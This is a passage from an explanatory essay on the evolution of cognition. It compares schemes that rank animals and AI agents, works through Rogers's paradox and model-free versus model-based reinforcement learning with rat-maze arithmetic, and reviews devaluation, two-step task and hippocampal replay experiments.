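A simple model shows that copying requires little and may achieve little. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined an animal called the snerdwump, which lives in an environment with two possible states, each suited to a different behaviour. Individual learners give up some fitness to find out which state they are in. Copiers do whatever a randomly chosen member of the previous generation did. Snerdwumps inherit their way of learning, so the more successful type becomes more common.

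Suppose a snerdwump has a fitness of 2 if its behaviour suits the environment and 0 if it does not, so that guessing gives an average of 1. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour, but learning lowers its fitness by 0.5, to 1.5. Each generation, the environment has a 20 per cent chance of an upheaval, after which its two states are equally likely.

The first copier is born among individual learners, so whoever it copies was right one generation ago. There is an 80 per cent chance that nothing has changed since, in which case the copier's fitness is 2. After an upheaval, the copied behaviour is no better than a guess and gives an average fitness of 1. The copier's expected fitness is therefore 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. This is higher than the individual learners' 1.5, so copiers spread.

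As they spread, they increasingly copy one another, and their information gets older. When three-quarters of the population are copiers, a copier has a 25 per cent chance of copying an individual learner, whose information is one generation old. It has an 18.75 per cent chance of getting information that is two generations old, and so on. The chance that information is still good falls by a fifth with each generation. The copier's advantage over guessing is the sum of all these possibilities:

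0.25 × 0.8 + 0.1875 × 0.64 + 0.1406 × 0.512 + … = 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.072 + … = 0.5

The copier's fitness is now 1.5, the same as an individual learner's. Rogers's general formula for a copier's fitness, leaving out any cost of copying, is

w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

where w is the fitness from guessing, b is the benefit of being right, p is the share of copiers and u is the chance of an upheaval. With w and b both equal to 1 and u equal to 0.2, it gives these results:

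| Share of copiers | Fitness of a copier | Fitness of an individual learner | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.29 | 1.50 | 1.31 |

Copying at first raises the population's average fitness, from 1.5 with no copiers to 1.58 when half the population copies. But copiers are still fitter than individual learners at that point, so they keep spreading until the gain is gone. Above 75 per cent copiers, individual learners are fitter, so their share grows again. The population therefore settles at 75 per cent copiers, with average fitness back at 1.5.

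Researchers call this Rogers's paradox. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, say the result isn't really paradoxical, although it violates many researchers' intuitions. They found that it still holds when generations overlap and the young can copy adults of different ages.

The paradox depends on the environment changing. In *Model 18*, a worked simulation by Alex Mesoudi, individual learners find the right behaviour only half the time, and copiers settle at around 80 per cent of the population without raising its average fitness. When Mesoudi stopped the environment from changing, copiers almost took over, and average fitness rose well above what individual learners achieve. He also reproduced a solution to the paradox, published by Enquist and colleagues in 2007, in which a "critical learner" copies first and experiments only if the copied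 behaviour turns out to be wrong. Critical learners replace both the individual learners and the copiers, and they raise average fitness.

Rogers was writing about human culture, but his model is also useful for judging Dennett's tower. A snerdwump that copies neither predicts the result of its action nor learns from reward. It needs other snerdwumps that have found out what works. Internal simulation and copying are thus different ways for a creature to avoid physical trial and error. It can run the test in its own head or use the result of a test that another creature ran. Either ability could exist without the other, so copying belongs beside simulation, not above it. The critical learner needs only one more ability, which is to tell whether a behaviour has worked.

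More capable minds do not always gain more from copying. In the simulations in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, selection for social learning rose and then fell as the agents' capacity to represent their environment increased.

Dennett could reply that his Gregorian creatures do much more than copy, because they use words to improve their own thinking. That is a fair reason to place them at the top, but not to rank social learning in general above planning.

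### Sorting by selection and by learning

Other writers have drawn up their own lists, which often disagree because the writers are sorting different things. *Evolutionary Epistemology* (1974), an essay by the psychologist Donald Campbell, starts from nearly the same idea as Dennett. Campbell held that all gains in knowledge come from blind variation and the selective retention of what works. He described ten levels at which this happens, each of which spares a creature some of the searching it would otherwise do at a lower level. For example, a bat can use echoes to detect a cave wall without touching it.

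Campbell's levels run from blind movement without memory, through devices such as echolocation, to habit and instinct. The higher levels are thought that relies on vision, then thought that relies on memory, followed by imitation, language, the accumulation of culture and science. The levels nest because earlier selection must have established each shortcut. A bat's hearing saves it from collisions only because its ancestors' hearing was tested against real obstacles. But Campbell admitted that habit, instinct and the visual recognition of objects are too intertwined to put in a simple order. He also placed imitation above thought, which raises the same problem as Dennett's top floor, since a creature can copy without thinking ahead.

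Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, two Israeli theorists of evolution, sort animals by how they learn. In their scheme, the first animals with nerve cells could get used to a harmless stimulus or become more sensitive to a harmful one. Animals with a central nervous system then gained limited associative learning. After that came unlimited associative learning, followed by imagination and, in humans, symbols and culture. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define unlimited associative learning by five features:

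1. The animal can learn about a compound stimulus, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell.
2. The stimulus can be new to the animal, with no inborn or previously learned significance.
3. Something the animal has learned about can become the basis for learning about something else, so that long chains of associations build up.
4. The animal can connect a stimulus with an outcome that comes after the stimulus has ended.
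5. The animal can quickly change the value it puts on a stimulus or action, for example when a food it liked turns bad.

"Unlimited" means that no animal could live long enough to form all the associations it is capable of forming. Limited associative learning cannot handle compound stimuli or link events separated in time. This division cuts across Godfrey-Smith's, because an animal can learn about events and about its own actions in either the limited or the unlimited way.

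Ginsburg and Jablonka infer from published experiments that unlimited associative learning is present in most vertebrates, in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and in some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. They think it is probably absent in sea slugs, roundworms, and earthworms and their relatives. If they are right, it evolved three times. They separately propose that it is a sign of consciousness.

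The evidence that the five features occur together is indirect. Researchers have found several of them in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but in separate experiments. Honeybees have learned about compound stimuli by sight and formed chains of associations by smell, but Birch and colleagues concede that two different mechanisms might be responsible, neither of which amounts to the full capacity. They argue that each feature would be of little use in realistic surroundings without the rest, not that the features logically imply one another. For example, recognising a complex pattern that means food does not help much if the animal cannot change its mind when a predator moves in nearby. An animal with only three of the features would count against this argument, and the stage might then have to be split.

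### Sorting by the design of the nervous system

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), Barron, Halina and Klein object to lists of abilities, including Dennett's. Suppose somebody proposes language as a major transition. If language helped the first creatures that had it, ordinary natural selection can explain it, and no special category is needed. If it was useful only once everybody had it, its later benefits cannot explain how it began, because natural selection cannot act on benefits that do not exist yet.

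They sort animals instead by the computational architecture of their nervous systems, meaning the basic ways in which information can flow and be stored. They chose five architectures because each changed what could evolve next:

1. In a decentralised system, such as the nerve net of a hydra, there is no brain, and different parts of the body respond to local signals.
2. In a centralised system, such as a flatworm's, information flows mainly in one direction, from the senses through a brain to the body.
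3. In a recurrent system, such as an insect's, signals also loop back, so that information can remain active after a stimulus has gone.
4. In a laminated system, found in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives, many looping subsystems work on the same information in parallel.
5. In a reflective system, which they illustrate with the human brain, the brain can represent and alter its own flow of control, much as a computer program might rewrite its own code.

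The step to recurrence shows how such a change could be useful immediately. A brain with loops can use the same cells several times instead of growing additional layers, which saves energy. The first animals with loops may have had no new abilities, but their descendants were able to evolve new kinds of working memory, which let them learn about events separated in time. Barron and colleagues accept that the example is speculative, because brains do not fossilise. They are trying to explain how the transitions could have happened, not to prove that they happened that way.

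They describe the five steps as "cumulative but not progressive". Each step depends on the earlier ones, so their order is stricter than Godfrey-Smith's, but later brains are not better. A roundworm can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and recurrent networks are harder to train than simpler ones. Still, their only example of the fifth architecture is human, which is awkward given their warning against choosing transitions because they lead to us.

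Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, argues that the list starts too late. Before any animal had nerve cells, unspecialised cells could already coordinate with their neighbours, for example in sheets of tissue that contracted together. He calls this collective coordination, or "transition zero". Two later stages match the first two architectures on the other list. In specialised coordination, certain cells, such as neurons, took over the job. In integrated coordination, those cells formed tissues and organs that could control a larger body. Nejad Kourki writes about coordination to avoid deciding whether an animal without nerves has cognition. But if choosing a broader word can move the bottom rung of the ladder, the rung's position is partly a matter of definition.

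### Sorting by how animals control their actions

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), sorts animals by how they direct and supervise their own behaviour. He describes four types of agent, each based on an extinct group of our ancestors, whose abilities he infers from living animals. The earliest vertebrates were goal-directed agents. Like a lizard hunting insects, they could pursue a goal and hold back when the moment was wrong. Early mammals were intentional agents, which could compare possible actions before choosing one, as he thinks squirrels do. Ancient apes were rational agents, which could also monitor their own decisions and understand why things happen. Humans became socially normative agents, who form shared goals and hold one another to shared standards. Tomasello doesn't count a roundworm as an agent, because it responds to its surroundings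 without controlling its actions in pursuit of a goal.

This scheme comes closer than most to Dennett's distinction between acting and planning, but it follows a single line of descent. Tracing the ancestors of any species, human or octopus, produces a sequence, but that sequence cannot show that other animals must pass through the same stages. If crows plan, for example, their ability did not evolve through early mammals.

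In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) think that human-centred ranking persists even among researchers who reject it. Comparative psychologists often call a kind of cognition "higher" or "advanced", whereas biologists rarely speak of higher locomotion or sophisticated metabolism. Researchers have called crows "feathered apes", but they don't describe apes by comparing them to crows. Barton and Barrett also doubt that cognition can be separated from how an animal senses and moves. If they are right, "planning" in a crow and in an ape may not be the same capacity, and it makes less sense to put the two animals on the same rung.

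### One criterion for the whole list

Lists of this kind are modelled on the list of major transitions in the history of life that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published in 1995. Its eight entries include the origins of chromosomes, many-celled bodies and human language. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, explains why critics found the list miscellaneous. In some entries, units that used to reproduce independently became parts of a larger whole, as single cells did when they formed bodies. Others are changes in how organisms store and pass on information. Language is on the list only for the second reason, because it did not fuse people into a larger organism.

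The critics wanted one criterion for the whole list, so that its entries would have something in common and researchers could learn about some entries by studying others. Saberi applies the same demand to lists of cognitive transitions. He thinks Barron and colleagues meet it by using architecture as their criterion, and Ginsburg and Jablonka by using learning. He regards the two schemes as complementary and says their lists more or less correspond.

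The middle stages match less closely, however. Ginsburg and Jablonka credit both honeybees and vertebrates with unlimited associative learning, but Barron and colleagues say insects and vertebrates have different architectures. Barron and colleagues also mention associative learning in sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, while Ginsburg and Jablonka link associative learning to the arrival of a central nervous system. They say there is no easy mapping between their list and others.

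Dennett's tower only partly meets Saberi's demand. The first three floors differ from one another in where a candidate is tested. The fourth differs from them in who made the tools the creature thinks with, which is an important difference but belongs to a separate series.

### Classifications for machines

Computer scientists have sorted artificial agents in similar ways. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe four basic kinds of agent, which a self-driving taxi can illustrate. A simple reflex agent brakes when the car in front brakes. A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of what it cannot see, such as a car in its blind spot. A goal-based agent chooses a turn because it leads to the passenger's destination. A utility-based agent can weigh a faster route against a safer one.

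Russell and Norvig treat learning, including learning from reward, as something a designer can add to any of their four kinds of agent. A chess program may search through future moves by rules its programmers wrote and never learn from a win or a loss. It is Popperian in the strict sense without being Skinnerian, so planning does not in principle require learning from reward. If every animal that plans also learns from reward, the explanation must lie in how animals evolved.

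Pearl's ladder of causation, which he presented with Dana Mackenzie in *The Book of Why* (2018), has three rungs. The first is association, or the probability of Y given that one observes X, written P(Y | X). The second is intervention, or the probability of Y if one brings X about, written P(Y | do(X)). The third concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened if things had been different. The first two can differ greatly. For example, a flock of birds in a tree may be a good sign that its fruit is ripe, but chasing birds into the tree will not ripen the fruit.

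This order has a logical basis. Observations alone do not generally settle what an intervention would do, and the results of interventions do not generally settle what would have happened otherwise. But the order ranks questions rather than creatures. Pearl puts most animals on the first rung, yet a rat that presses a lever is finding out what happens when it intervenes. It may be unable to predict the results of actions it has not tried.

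In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a very different kind of list, with five levels for tracking the company's progress: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as educated people, agents that can act on a user's behalf, "innovators" that help with invention, and systems that can do the work of an organisation. These levels describe performance and don't specify how a system achieves it. A level also doesn't always require the one below it, since automatic trading programs were taking actions long before chatbots could reason well.

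### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Stages | Is the order supposed to be necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | How creatures generate and test candidates | 4 | The groups nest, but lineages may have taken the steps in overlapping ways |
| Godfrey-Smith | Kinds of learning and reasoning | 8 | The first three nest, perhaps only as a matter of fact; the rest form a network |
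| Campbell | The kind of search that a shortcut replaces | 10 | Shortcuts must rest on earlier selection, but the order of some levels is open |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Kinds of learning | 5 | Later stages build on earlier ones, and lineages can reach a stage separately |
| Barron and colleagues | Architecture of the nervous system | 5 | Yes, each step depends on earlier ones |
| Nejad Kourki | How the parts of a body coordinate | 3 | A sequence in early animals |
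| Tomasello | How animals control their actions | 4 | A sequence in the human line of descent |
| Russell and Norvig | What an agent uses to choose its actions | 4 | No, and a designer can add learning to any of them |
| Pearl | Kinds of causal question | 3 | Yes, for logical reasons |
| OpenAI, as reported | What work a system can do | 5 | The reported list is a way to track progress, not a claim about necessity |

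## How does choosing by simulation differ from choosing by habit?

Several of these schemes distinguish creatures that repeat previously rewarded actions from those that predict which actions will bring reward. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, have written both methods as calculations, so we can work out exactly when they lead to different choices.

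Imagine a rat that has run a maze many times. At a junction, the left corridor leads to cheese and the right corridor to water. The cheese is worth 10 to the rat and the water 6, so it goes left. An experimenter then feeds it the same cheese in a cage outside the maze and gives it a drug that makes it ill. Cheese is now worth 0 to the rat. Its next choice at the junction depends on what it has stored.

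### Storing the value of an action

A model-free learner keeps one number for each action and adjusts that number after every result:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value of the action, r is the reward the action just brought, and the arrow means "becomes". The prediction error, r − Q, is how much better or worse the result was than the stored value. The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the error to correct. If α is 0.2, each experience moves Q a fifth of the way toward r.

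The illness changes neither of the rat's two numbers, because the rat did not turn left or right in the other cage. If it always takes the action with the higher value, this happens when it returns:

| Trip | Value of left | Value of right | Choice | New value of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | Left | 10 + 0.2(0 − 10) = 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | Left | 8 + 0.2(0 − 8) = 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | Left | 6.4 + 0.2(0 − 6.4) = 5.12 |
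| 4 | 5.12 | 6 | Right | 5.12 |

The rat walks to the unwanted cheese three more times before it switches.

Most tasks take several actions, and only the last one brings a reward. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, deals with this by also counting the value of the situation that an action leads to:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the present situation, a is the action taken, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is any action available there. "Max" is the highest stored value among those actions. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

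Suppose that the left corridor now ends in a small room, with a door from there to the cheese, and set γ to 1 to keep the sums simple. A rat new to the maze starts with values of 0. Its first trip raises only the value of going through the door, to 2. On the second trip, the value of turning left rises by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, because the room it leads to now has some value. A drop in value spreads back to the left turn just as slowly. If both steps had reached a value of 10 before the illness, the rat would go left seven more times instead of three.

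### Predicting the outcome

A model-based chooser stores where its actions lead and what the outcomes are worth. It calculates the value of an action when it has to choose:

Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) R(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the creature takes action a, R(o) is what that outcome is worth now, and Σ means the sum over all possible outcomes. In the original maze, left always leads to cheese, so after the illness the value of going left is 1 × 0 = 0. The value of going right is 1 × 6 = 6, and the rat goes right on its first trip. The probabilities matter when an outcome is uncertain. If healthy cheese worth 10 were there only half the time, going left would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the rat would do better to go right for the water.

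To look further ahead, the chooser applies the same calculation to each situation it might reach:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)[R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The chooser now works out the Q on the right instead of using a stored number. It does this by considering the situations that could follow s′, then the situations that could follow those, until it reaches the end of the maze or stops looking.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, point out that the two rats differ in what they can do without further training, not in how fast they learn. Even with α set to 1, the fastest possible learning rate, the model-free rat would have to go left once and find the bad cheese there, while the model-based rat never has to make that trip.

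### Storing where actions lead

A creature can pass the cheese test without looking ahead step by step. The successor representation is a stored summary of where each action eventually leads, kept apart from what those places are worth. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* defines it as the expected number of future visits to each place, with later visits discounted. If M(a, s′) is that number for place s′ after action a, then

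Q(a) = Σ M(a, s′) R(s′)

For the left turn, M is 1 for the cheese and 0 for the water. The turn's value is therefore 1 × 10 + 0 × 6 = 10 before the illness and 1 × 0 + 0 × 6 = 0 afterwards. This rat also goes right at once, because it recalculates the value of the trip without retracing it.

A change of route is harder. Suppose the cheese is good again, and each corridor ends in a small room with a door. The experimenter swaps the doors, so that the left room now opens onto water and the right room onto cheese. The experimenter then puts the rat directly into each room, so it learns of the swap without passing the junction. A model-based rat can combine what it knew about the corridors with what it has just learned about the doors, and it turns right. A rat with a successor representation has updated its record of each room, but it still turns left, because its record of the left turn came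 from whole journeys and still predicts cheese.

| Change learned away from the junction | Model-free | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese becomes worthless | Left, wrong | Right, correct | Right, correct |
| Doors swapped | Left, wrong | Left, wrong | Right, correct |

The rat may not correct its mistake by repeating it. With α at 0.2, one trip changes its record for the left turn to 0.8 for cheese and 0.2 for water, which gives a value of 9.2. More trips bring that value down towards 6 but never below it, and the rat still believes that turning right is worth 6. It will find the cheese only if it sometimes turns right for some reason other than the value it expects there.

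In Blodgett's latent-learning experiment, part of the older evidence about planning, rats had to connect a new reward with a place they already knew. Russek and colleagues note that a successor representation can do that too. Blocking a passage gives the rat a problem more like the swapped doors, and is a better test of whether it can work out a new route.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which people took both kinds of test. They learned two sequences of three images, each followed by a reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and had to choose between the original starting images. People have more difficulty when the route changes than when the reward does, according to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, which cites this as support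 for the successor representation.

But a full planner could show the same weakness if it learned about rewards faster than about routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tested 130 low-risk drinkers and also simulated such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) think there is much evidence that people and animals use successor representations, but say nobody knows how they acquire them.

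### Practising in the head

Another intermediate design uses simulation to train habits. In Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, an agent learns from each real step and also records the outcome in an internal model. It then takes imaginary steps in the model and learns from them as if they were real. When it acts, it looks up the stored result. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes this as acting with no planning between perception and action.

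A Dyna rat that had become ill could imagine turning left and finding cheese worth 0. Three imaginary trips would lower the value of turning left from 10 to 5.12, and the rat would turn right on its first real trip. With enough practice on both corridors, it could also cope with the swapped doors. But if the experimenter put it back in the maze too soon, it would go left, just as a rat acting from habit would. Replaying old memories of good cheese would not help either, because the imaginary trips have to use what the rat knows now.

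In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested the idea on a simulated maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the goal. Agents that used a model of the maze to take 100 imaginary steps for every real one generally found the best route by their fourth trip. Agents without imaginary steps improved much more slowly, because they learned only one more step back from the goal on each trip. Halfway through the second trip, they knew what to do on the last square before the goal and almost nowhere else, while the agents with a model had already worked out good moves for much of the maze.

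These designs make it harder to separate Skinnerian from Popperian creatures. A Dyna agent works out consequences internally, as the strict sense of "Popperian" requires, but it may do so long before it has to choose. A creature with a successor representation considers consequences when it chooses, but it looks most of them up instead of working them out. Knowing that a creature "has a model" therefore doesn't tell us whether it can combine two facts it learned separately, or whether it can do so when it has to choose.

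### Rats and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran a real version of the cheese test in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let both groups press the lever but delivered no food.

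The rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less. Illness in general could not explain the difference, because the control rats had also acquired an aversion, which later tests confirmed was about as strong. The final test had to omit food because a rat that pressed and got a disgusting pellet could have learned to stop in the ordinary model-free way. Instead, the rats combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned later about the food. This is hard to reconcile with Thorndike's account, in which the reward strengthens an action without becoming part of what the animal has learned. But the result does not show that the rats looked ahead step by step, since a successor representation would be enough to produce it.

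Adams later found that the effect depends on the amount of training. After moderate training, rats press less for food they have come to dislike, but after extensive training they keep pressing. This is the classic evidence that an action can begin as a choice based on its outcome and become a habit. Brain damage can impair one of these and leave the other intact. Russek and colleagues describe experiments on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps control action. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum no longer adjusted when they came to dislike the food, while rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still adjusted even after overtraining.

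Overtraining does not always make an action habitual. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed one lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions, yet they still pressed it less if they had been able to drink alcohol just before the test. With training, some rats had become less sensitive to this prior access and others more sensitive. López, Soto and Bura (2016) also cite an earlier experiment, by Colwill and Triola, as evidence against the idea that enough training makes an action habitual.

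The evidence in people is more disputed. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* says that researchers have repeatedly replicated the overtraining effect in both animals and humans. But in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people experimentally. Repetition may well contribute to habits, but these results cast doubt on whether repetition alone is enough.

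Goal-directed actions can also be mistaken for habits if an experimenter doesn't make the reward unattractive enough, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Someone who has eaten a little chocolate, for example, may still want more, and so may sensibly keep working for it. This problem casts more doubt on reports of habit than on Adams and Dickinson's result, because their rats did change their behaviour.

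### The two-step task

An experimenter gets only one chance to see how an animal reacts to a spoiled reward, but the task in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) repeats the test on every trial. Seventeen adults each completed 201 trials in a brain scanner. They first chose between two Tibetan characters, called A and B here. Each character led to its own second screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other character's screen 30 per cent of the time. On the second screen they chose again, and either won money or did not. The chances of winning drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the participants had to keep learning.

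Model-free and model-based learners respond differently after choosing A, reaching B's usual screen by chance and winning. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again because A ended in a reward, whereas a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B because B leads to the winning screen more often. If the win raises that screen's value by 0.10, the model-based learner's value for B rises by 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 and its value for A by only 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03.

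The participants used both methods. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as simple reinforcement predicts, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the screen by the common or the rare route, as planning predicts. The effect of winning was clear in 14 of the 17 participants, and the planning effect in 10. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that combined the values from the two methods. The median weight was 61 per cent for model-free values and 39 per cent for model-based values, but the weights varied considerably between people.

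Brain scans unexpectedly showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free prediction errors, reflected both model-free and model-based values. People whose choices involved more planning also had a stronger model-based signal there. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain might use predictions from a model to train its habits, much as Dyna does. Because the scans measured blood flow, they could not show whether the two kinds of signal came from the same cells.

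The 61 and 39 per cent describe how people behaved in this task, not fixed proportions in the human mind. The experimenters had told participants that each character usually led to one screen and that this would not change. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people no real incentive to plan, and used data from a newer version with a larger payoff for planning. Someone who saw that planning brought little extra money could reasonably have planned less.

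*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises a rival explanation for the model-free part of the mixture, that people learn a string of actions and repeat it as a unit. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that habits need not involve any expectation of reward, so a habit may not be the same as a model-free value. Data from the two-step task are at least consistent with their view, because participants tended to repeat their first choice whether or not it was rewarded.

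The planning effect also does not prove that people ran through the task in their heads. The routes stayed the same and only the rewards changed, so a successor representation could account for much of the effect. The task is good evidence that people use the structure of a problem when they choose, but weaker evidence about how they use it.

### When is it worth simulating?

Simulation takes time because the number of possible futures multiplies with each step. A creature with five options at every step has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sequences to consider if it looks three steps ahead, and nearly ten million if it looks ten steps ahead. In practice it has to ignore most of them and may miss the best. Choosing by habit requires one comparison between stored values, however long the task is.

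Errors in a model also accumulate. If each prediction has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a ten-step forecast has about a 60 per cent chance of being right throughout (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and a 20-step forecast about 36 per cent. Model-free values come from rewards the creature has received, so errors in a model do not affect them.

A model can also keep an agent from finding a better option. In another of Sutton's experiments, a shortcut opened in a maze after the agents had learned a longer route. Agents that relied on their models kept to the long route because their models still showed the shortcut as closed. Only agents given a bonus for trying actions they had not tried for a long time found it, though they earned slightly less reward before it opened.

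Habits have drawbacks too. They take a lot of experience to form, and all of it has to come from acting in the world. They are also slow to change. If the cheese is poisoned and the rat needs three trips to learn to avoid it, eating it each time could kill the rat.

Planning is the better choice when a creature has little experience of a task, when something important has just changed, or when one mistake could be disastrous. It works best when the model is good and there are few steps to plan. Habit is better when the situation is stable and familiar. For example, a cat that has escaped from the same box 20 times gains little by planning how to open the latch. Habit is also better when a quick answer matters more than a slightly better one.

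This could explain why overtraining tends to produce habits. Daw and colleagues had earlier proposed that the brain relies on whichever method is currently less uncertain. A model is useful early on, because a creature can learn what follows each step from a few trials and join the steps together. Stored values need more trials, but eventually become reliable. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* gives more weight to the time that habits save, and tests the idea by simulating the rat experiments. Both explanations treat the change from planning to habit as sensible, although Dennett's ordering ranks habit below planning.

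Habits can also be more sensitive to context than people assume. Drummond and Niv (2024) point out that somebody walking home out of habit still turns left at the correct intersection, because the habit is tied to that place. Deliberation takes mental effort, and people may fall back on habit when they are busy with something else. Someone who has recently moved may know the new address but still take the turn to the old one when deep in thought.

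## Do any animals simulate actions before taking them?

Rats stop pressing a lever for food they have come to dislike, but they could do that without being Popperian in the strict sense. The best behavioural evidence of internal simulation would be a correct choice on the first try that depends on a predicted outcome and that the animal's past rewards cannot explain.

First attempts matter because an animal that has succeeded once may repeat what worked. But earlier rewards can influence a first attempt too. Suppose a raven that has often traded bottle caps for food has to pick a cap from a tray and keep it until somebody comes to trade. If it succeeds, it might have predicted the trade, or it might just have come to like bottle caps. Inborn routines cause a similar problem, since an animal can perform one correctly the first time without predicting anything.

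Researchers can also look for simulation in the brain. They have to show that brain activity represents a possible future and that the animal's choice depends on that activity.

### Place cells that run ahead of the rat

The hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for remembering places and events, contains place cells, which respond to particular locations. Researchers who record enough of these cells can work out where a rat is. While a rat stands still, its place cells sometimes fire in the order they would if it were moving along a path, but within about a tenth of a second. Researchers call this replay, although the path can be a shortcut that the rat has never used.

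*Is there a pilot in the brain?*, a review of how animals navigate, cites a similar finding by Johnson and Redish that place cells for the paths ahead briefly became active when rats reached a choice point. The rats may have been considering their options, but the activity might only reflect what usually comes next.

In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) designed a task that required new routes. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. The chocolate alternated between a random well and a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and moved the next day. The random well was different in each of the first 19 rounds, so every trip home in those rounds was a new combination of start and goal.

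When a rat paused away from home, its place cells often fired in a sequence that ran from its current position to the home well. The sequences matched the path it was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 rounds. When the rat was about to go somewhere else, they matched that route instead, with less representation of the home well. The cells' tracing of the route beforehand would not be explained by the rat moving towards places it had come to value, which could get it home without planning.

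The sequences may still not have caused the choice, since a rat could have already decided where to go and the sequence could have merely reflected that decision. Pfeiffer and Foster also did not know whether such sequences could find the best route around a barrier, because their arena had no barriers. They speculated that a sequence might link the places along a route to their value, and that the rat could then use these links as it ran. That would be closer to Dyna's imaginary practice than to comparing options at the moment of choice.

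### Replay that does not predict the next choice

*Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) reports a very different result. The researchers trained four rats on a maze with eight outer arms, one of which gave a large reward. A rat that found this arm could return for 4 to 15 rewards before the reward moved to another arm without warning. On each trial, the rat had to keep its nose in a central port for 2 to 20 seconds before choosing an arm, which gave it time to plan.

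The rats' place cells often represented other parts of the maze during these pauses. But representing an arm did not make a rat more or less likely to visit it next. The cells more often represented arms that had reliably given rewards, even after the reward had moved, and arms the rat had not visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps maintain memories and does not directly guide the next choice.

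They also pointed out that earlier experiments made it hard to distinguish a plan to visit a place from a memory of being rewarded there. Pfeiffer and Foster's home well was both the rat's usual destination and its most reliable source of chocolate. Memory of past rewards is a less convincing explanation for the sequences that matched trips to other wells.

Replay might support both memory and planning. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they tended to replay paths they had visited less in the recent past. Evidence that rats use replay to deliberate is limited. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* reports that replay occurred mostly at the reward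 site between trials. One rat replayed a path up an arm where it would get a shock and then a path up the safe arm, as if comparing them, but it could not choose between the arms on those trials.

Rodents may also be able to take a new route without these sequences. As its title suggests, *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* describes rodents reaching a familiar goal by new paths while the hippocampus was not working. Either they were not planning or another part of the brain was doing the planning.

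### Rats that control their own place cells

Replay during a pause could be automatic, like a tune running through someone's head. *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (Lai, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) tested whether rats could activate the representation of a chosen place on purpose. Each rat wore a harness and ran on a large ball to move through a virtual arena towards a visible goal, while a computer learned which patterns of hippocampal activity went with which locations. The researchers then disconnected the ball, so that the rat could move through the arena only by producing the right hippocampal activity.

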